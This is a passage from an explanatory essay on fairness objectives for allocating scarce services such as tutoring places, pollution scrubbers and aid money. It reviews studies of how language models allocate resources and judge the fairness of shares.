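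The egalitarian version can recommend levelling down, because it counts the bank's profit and the gap between groups but not how well applicants do overall. The Rawlsian version avoids this, and a planner could add the applicants' average utility as a third goal. Another weakness is that Gupta and colleagues chose the costs and benefits themselves. In a real system, the parties would probably disagree about these numbers as much as about the principle.

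When a provider uses its own revenue as the outcome, the mean objective is distorted most, because it becomes ordinary profit maximisation. A prioritarian objective does not help, because maximising the logarithm of revenue per customer favours the least profitable customers, who need not be the worst off. Treatment parity still means the same thing, since it concerns only who gets the service, but equal access to a harmful service is no benefit. The provider should at least not be the only one to define and measure success. In Sierra Leone, for example, Google had a separate organisation design and score the tests, without telling it which students had used the tutor.

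### When one person's service affects another

So far each person's outcome has depended only on their own treatment. If one person's treatment also affects other people, the best allocation can change even under the mean objective. Suppose tutoring a group B student frees a teacher to help the rest of the class, which adds a total of five points to their scores. A group B place then adds 11 points overall and a group A place adds 10, so group B students get places first.

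*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* examines an extreme case, in which the things an agency treats are not the people who benefit. The agency can install scrubbers on 459 coal-fired power plants, and the wind carries pollution from each plant to many of 35,036 postal areas. The exposure of area i to scrubbers is

Ā_i = (1/J) Σ_j H_ij · A_j

where A_j is 1 if plant j has a scrubber and 0 if not, H_ij measures how much of the plant's pollution reaches the area, and J is the number of plants. The model assumes that an area's death rate changes in proportion to its exposure. Each scrubber then has a fixed effect on each group of areas, whatever the agency does with the other plants, so the agency can add up the effects plant by plant. In other words, the assumption makes the mean objective decomposable again. The price is that the model cannot allow for diminishing returns,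 for instance if a second scrubber upwind of a town mattered less than the first.

Treatment parity is the objective most affected here, because a single scrubber serves rich and poor areas at once and the groups have no separate treatment rates to compare. For the same reason, the agency cannot use group-specific cutoffs. It can still compare the groups' outcomes, but it has fewer ways to change them. In one simulation, most scrubbers helped one group and harmed the other, so the agency could protect the second group only by reducing the first group's benefits.

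In an analysis using the records of 2.2 million older Americans, fairer policies prevented fewer deaths. The agency needed a budget of at least 30% of the cost of equipping every plant to give less poor areas the same benefit as the best policy at 20%, while minimising the gap with poorer areas. With a budget of 10%, the method found no policy that was both fair and undominated. Some affordable policy must be undominated at any budget, so this result probably reflects how the method approximates the frontier.

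Tutoring trials have to deal with interference too. In Sierra Leone, many teachers taught both AI and comparison classrooms, so spillovers could have biased the results in either direction. Google argues that any spillover would make the tutor look less effective, because ideas from the AI lessons would help the comparison classrooms. But if teachers spent extra time preparing AI lessons and neglected their other classes, the comparison classrooms would do worse and the tutor would look more effective than it was. Staff stationed at the schools saw almost no sharing of the tutor between classrooms, but they generally stayed outside during lessons and may not have noticed a change in teachers' effort.

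Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising whole schools, so that most spillovers stay within one arm of the trial. This design requires more schools and measures the effect of serving everyone in a school, which may differ from the effect of serving a few.

### When people respond to the rule

A rule learned from past data can also stop working once people know about it. Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide who could receive social programmes. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that after local officials learned the formula, an unusual number of households began to score just below the cutoff.

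Objectives that favour the worse off are the most vulnerable to gaming, because they reward people for appearing worse off. Suppose the school uses maximin and judges need by a screening test. Twenty group A students deliberately score 35, below group B's 40, and take 20 of the 50 places. Group B then gets 30 places instead of 40. The total gain rises from 340 points to 380, since group A students benefit more from tutoring. A planner who monitored only the average gain would think the programme was improving, even though it served fewer of the students it was meant to put first.

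The mean objective is harder to exploit because few people know how much a service would help them. But people can still imitate the characteristics that predict a large effect. For example, if the Kenyan clinics paid people who said they walked more than five kilometres, more patients might say they did.

Staff respond as well. Oreopoulos and Low dropped one Tennessee school because staff moved students between grades, which undid the random assignment. The programme's rule also changed who took part, because students left the remedial sessions when their scores rose above a threshold. A student who liked the sessions would therefore have had a reason not to improve. Of the first-year students who continued into the next autumn, 46% had left this way.

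Such exits can bias what a system learns from its current users. If a service works, the people it helps most may leave, and the results for those who remain make it look ineffective. Oreopoulos and Low avoided this by continuing to count students after they left. In their data, dropping these students would hardly have changed the estimated effect, but the students who remained in the AI programme had started significantly behind those who remained in the comparison grades.

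A softer cutoff reduces the incentive to cheat. Gupta and colleagues study rules in which the chance of acceptance changes gradually with a person's score. Under a hard cutoff, a student who scores a few points lower can go from having no chance of a place to being certain of one. Under one gradual rule, scoring five points lower would raise a borderline student's chance only from 50% to 73%. The school could also average several past tests or rely on facts that are hard to change. None of this helps if the rule is unfair to begin with. A gradual rule also leaves some of the neediest students without a place by chance.

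### What is scarce when software is cheap

Most of the examples so far involve a limited number of places, but software is cheap to copy. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the Tennessee programme costs about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. For the price of one $3,000 tutoring place, a school could give 200 students the software for a year.

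Computing power could still be scarce if the best tutor used an expensive model. But computing power can be divided, which changes the allocation that maximizes the mean. Suppose a student's gain is proportional to the square root of the computing time they receive, and the same amount of time that gains a group A student 10 points gains a group B student 6. The total gain is largest when time is shared in proportion to the squares of these numbers, so each group A student gets about 2.8 times as much as each group B student. Group B therefore gets some time, whereas it got nothing when the school allocated whole places. Under maximin, group B would still get all the time for as long as it remained behind.

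Attention currently seems to be a tighter limit. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried the AI tutor at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In two districts that Stanford researchers studied, students used an AI tutor for an average of about two minutes a week in one and five in the other, according to LA School Report. The schools had expected two 30-minute sessions a week.

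The attention one student gives the tutor doesn't reduce the attention another can give it. If attention is the only limit, the mean, prioritarian and maximin objectives therefore mostly agree, as they do when there are places for everyone. Each student gives up other uses of the time they spend with the tutor. The university students participated much less in their courses, which may be why their grades fell. Equal access is the most misleading measure of fairness here, because a school can give everyone an account while only some students use it. The school should compare students' use and learning instead.

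Human support usually remains scarce. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students used the tutor for the full 12 hours requested, but trained teachers planned and led the lessons, and each school had a staff member to prepare the devices. A school that gives everyone the software still has to decide which students get a teacher's help with it, and the same conflicts arise in allocating those hours. But more human contact is not always worthwhile. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of a reading platform in which human tutors got students to use it more without improving their achievement.

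To allocate staff time well, the school needs to know how much a person's help adds for students who already have the tutoring software. None of the three trials measured this. A school could find out by giving every student the software and using a lottery within each range of starting scores to choose who also gets regular help from a teacher.

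## What do language models do when they allocate?

Each policy in the earlier sections has an objective that somebody chose and wrote down. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such objective. If a school described its 100 students to a language model and asked who should get the 50 places, the model would produce a list, but the school would have to infer the objective from the model's choices.

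### Inferring an objective

Suppose the model gives 45 places to group A and five to group B. Maximizing the mean would give group B none, and maximizing Gini welfare would give it 40. The model may be maximizing the mean with occasional mistakes, or it may be giving group B's gains some extra weight.

A common model of imperfect choice makes the probability of an option proportional to e^(β · value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If each place is a choice between a group A student who would gain 10 points and a group B student who would gain 6, a 90% share for group A fits a mean-maximiser with β = 0.55. It fits equally well a planner with β = 1 who gives group B's gains a weight of 1.3. We could tell the two apart by asking about a case where both students would gain 8 points. The mean-maximiser would split the places evenly, while the planner who favours group B would give it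 about 92%.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to models playing three games about shared resources. They estimate how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs, and the environment. At the same time, they estimate how often it plans only one step ahead, repeats its last action or chooses at random. A low contribution to a common fund could come from indifference to the partner or from poor planning, and a researcher who estimated only the weights could mistake poor planning for indifference.

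The weights inferred from standard preference tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, although a description fitted to one game somewhat predicted behaviour in the others. A questionnaire about a model's values is therefore an unreliable guide to how the model will allocate.

Language models may also have no stable objective when they allocate. *Street-Level AI* (2025) reports that two runs of the same model could rank the same households for homelessness help in markedly different orders. The rankings matched none of the established principles for setting priorities.

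### Total output against equality

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models play the mayor of a small town. The mayor assigns tasks in mathematics and factual research to 12 members, which are smaller language models of varying ability. Members earn a commission for every task they receive, whether or not they solve it. Each of the 63 simulations has 50 tasks, and the mayor can reassign a task if a member fails.

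Shi and colleagues measured efficiency by return on investment, which is tasks solved relative to computing cost. They measured inequality by the Gini index of the number of tasks each member received. Their overall score multiplies the return by one minus the Gini index. They also ran simple coded rules for comparison.

| Mayor | Gini index | Return | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model overall) | 0.41 | 54 | 30.1 |
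| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of any model) | 0.55 | 69 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.38 | 35 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 0.59 | 44 | 18.0 |
| Code: choose at random | 0.18 | 34 | 27.6 |
| Code: choose whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.04 | 39 | 36.5 |
| Code: choose among members with the best returns | 0.75 | 122 | 31.2 |

Every model distributed tasks more unequally than random choice did. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian, favouring total output even when this causes severe inequality.

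The returns make this hard to accept as it stands. A competent output-maximiser should have come close to 122, but no model passed 70. The models accepted a lot of inequality without getting most of the output it could have produced, and the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks beat Grok 4 on both equality and return. Some of the inequality seems to come from relying too much on the members' test scores, which the mayor saw at the start. Grok 4's task counts correlated at 0.88 with those scores but only 0.26 with the returns that members actually achieved.

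"Utilitarian" is also an odd word for what the models did. Every task pays a commission to whoever receives it, so a planner maximising the members' total earnings would have no reason to favour the capable ones. The output belongs to the town's project, whereas in the school the students who get places are the ones who gain.

Shi and colleagues also limited nine of the models to one sentence of reasoning, and report that less reasoning made them more utilitarian. Inequality rose in eight of the nine, but the return rose in only five.

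These models date from March to September 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, which may come much closer to the coded rules. The mayor's instructions were to allocate "fairly and efficiently", without specifying how much output to give up for equality, and the models' Gini indices ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. An organisation that writes such a prompt leaves the choice of objective to whichever model it uses.

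### Who gets the money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The claimants' names signalled their race and gender, and the appeals gave different reasons for the need. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side or divided $10,000 among them.

The direction of bias depended on the task. When models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When models ranked appeals together, Asian claimants placed 0.07 positions below white claimants, while Black claimants were level with white claimants. These effects are small, but a tester who used only one task would have reached a conclusion that depended on which task they chose.

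Disguising the test by making the appeals describe different situations had a larger effect. When the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, the median model split the money equally every time. When the situations also differed, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, about 5% of an equal four-way share ($2,500). Part of the rise may be noise, because amounts vary more when the appeals differ, and Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. Still, an audit that changes only the name can make a model look fairer than it would be in use.

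Why someone needed help had a much larger effect than race or gender. The models gave claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, $469 more than those who had made a risky choice, such as quitting a job. They gave claimants who blamed something like drinking $795 more if the claimants said they were in recovery. Most of the objectives in the earlier sections would ignore how someone came to need help, unless it changed how much good the money would do. The models may have been rewarding good conduct, or they may have predicted that the money would do more for someone in recovery, and the amounts alone are not enough to tell which.

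Lukk did not ask people to divide the same money, and does not claim to know how the models would behave in any particular service. An organisation that plans to use a model should test it on the task it will perform, with cases as varied as the real ones.

### Judging one's own share

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put each model in the position of a recipient, as one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. They tell the model what each item is worth to its pirate and which items that pirate gets, then ask whether the share is acceptable or whether it would swap with another pirate. Each model gets the same questions, in the same order, that 150 people answered in 2024.

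The table shows how often people and two of the models accepted their share, averaged over the different ways of asking.

| What the allocation guarantees | People | Phi-4 (small model) | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody prefers another pirate's share | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Everyone gets at least a quarter of the total, by their own values | 66% | 64% | 47% |
| Any envy would vanish if one item were removed from the other share | 39% | 22% | 4% |
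| Everyone gets at least what they could secure by making four piles and taking the worst | 46% | 19% | 1% |

People and models rank the guarantees in roughly the same order, but most models accept the weaker ones far less often. The models took more than 80% of the swaps that benefited both sides, while people took less than half. Many people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Only three models made more selfish swaps than people did, so the finding that models are more self-interested rests largely on how rarely they made generous ones.

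Framing changed the answers of both people and models. When the question changed from whether the share was acceptable to whether to keep it or swap, the proportion of people content with their share fell from 73% to 31%. The proportion for GPT-5.6-Terra fell only from 30% to 26%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%. Seeing what the other pirates got changed models' answers more than people's. It raised acceptance from 4% to 43% for Gemma 3 and lowered it from 33% to 19% for GPT-5.6-Terra, while people's acceptance rose only from 80% to 86%.

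Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard a model applied usually depended on the question it was asked. A model shown only its own share mostly checked whether it had a quarter of the total. When asked about swaps, a model mostly considered its own payoff, unless the allocation was already envy-free.

Newer models do not necessarily come closer to human judgement. GPT-5.6-Terra is much newer than the models in Shi and colleagues' study, but it matched people's answers less often than the small Phi-4 did. This matters most for assistants that negotiate for someone, since they might turn down offers their users would have accepted. The study cannot show how often that would happen, because the treasure was imaginary and refusing a share had no real consequences.

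### Do the findings conflict?

Shi and colleagues report that models tolerate severe inequality, while Han and colleagues report that models have stricter standards of fairness than people. But in the first study the model plays a mayor who divides work among others and receives no share, and in the second it plays a pirate who judges the share it receives. A purely self-interested pirate would also reject small shares, so high standards for its own share are not evidence of concern for equality among others.

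The measures also differ, because an allocation can be free of envy and still very unequal. If Ann values her share at $90 and Ben values his at $40, each could still prefer their own share because they value different things.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide items fairly among other people. The models often produced allocations that were efficient or free of envy, but rarely the most equal one. In one problem, 33% of people proposed the perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did.

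A medical study appears to point the other way. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 cases, each with two defensible options. When one option represented justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, and most of those choices favoured what the researchers call equal distribution over priority for the neediest. But their definition of equal distribution concerns whether a very expensive therapy is justified if it takes a disproportionate share of the budget. A planner who wanted the most health for the money might also refuse that therapy.

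Zhao and colleagues also found that models' choices depended strongly on whether a committee, a medical team or an individual was deciding, and hardly at all on which model was answering. They see this as deference to authority. But among the GPT responses they analysed, 324 of the 357 that involved a justice option came from cases with a committee, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether naming a committee makes a model choose justice.

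### Giving the model an objective

The easiest remedy is to state the objective in the prompt. When Shi and colleagues added "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", along with a threat of dismissal or a promise of a stronger position, the Gini index fell by 0.08 on average and the return fell by 6 or 7 points. Both versions included the instruction to be fair, so the experiment cannot show whether the threat or the promise had any effect. Most of the models still distributed tasks very unequally.

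More specific instructions have had mixed results. When Hosseini and Khanna told models that they cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced the most equal allocation only about 17% of the time. The models tended to give each item in turn to whoever valued it most, and they made mistakes in comparing values, though newer models may make fewer. Abels and colleagues described 24 sets of priorities in words to three more recent models. The models' choices broadly reflected the instructions, but the weights varied with the model and the game. A prompt can therefore shift a model's choices in the intended direction, but it does not reliably set how much one person's gain counts relative to another's.

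Han and colleagues also tried training models on human judgements, using 1,190 answers from their participants. On questions about whether a share was acceptable, Phi-4 learned to answer "yes" every time, which raised its accuracy without teaching it to tell fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3 became much less accurate on questions about swaps. The dataset was small, so more data might well produce better results.

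Even if training succeeds, someone still has to decide what the model should learn. People split almost evenly over some of the pirates' shares, so a model that learns the most common answer ignores the views of nearly half the people. In Lukk's study, models already share a well-documented human tendency to give less to people whose need seems to be their own fault, and Lukk doubts that they should.

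The remaining option is for the model to supply estimates and an explicit optimiser to make the allocation. The model might read each student's file and estimate the gain from tutoring, and a program would then fill the places according to the school's chosen objective. None of these studies tested this arrangement, but some of their results favour it. Two of Shi and colleagues' coded rules scored higher overall than every model. Hosseini and Khanna found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 usually picked the perfectly equal allocation from a menu but rarely produced it themselves, which suggests that the calculation was part of the difficulty. An optimiser also gives the same allocation whenever it receives the same estimates, unless it includes a deliberate lottery.

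The estimates can still be wrong or biased. Suppose the school gives group B's gains a weight of 1.5. With the true gains of 10 and 6, a place is worth 10 in group A and 9 in group B, so group A comes first. If the model estimates the gains as 9 and 7, a place appears to be worth 9 in group A and 10.5 in group B, so group B comes first. Names might also influence the estimates, as they influenced the ratings in Lukk's study, so the school should remove them before the model reads the files. It can then compare the model's estimates with students' actual gains in a trial. If the model only named the students who should get places, the school would have no estimates to check.
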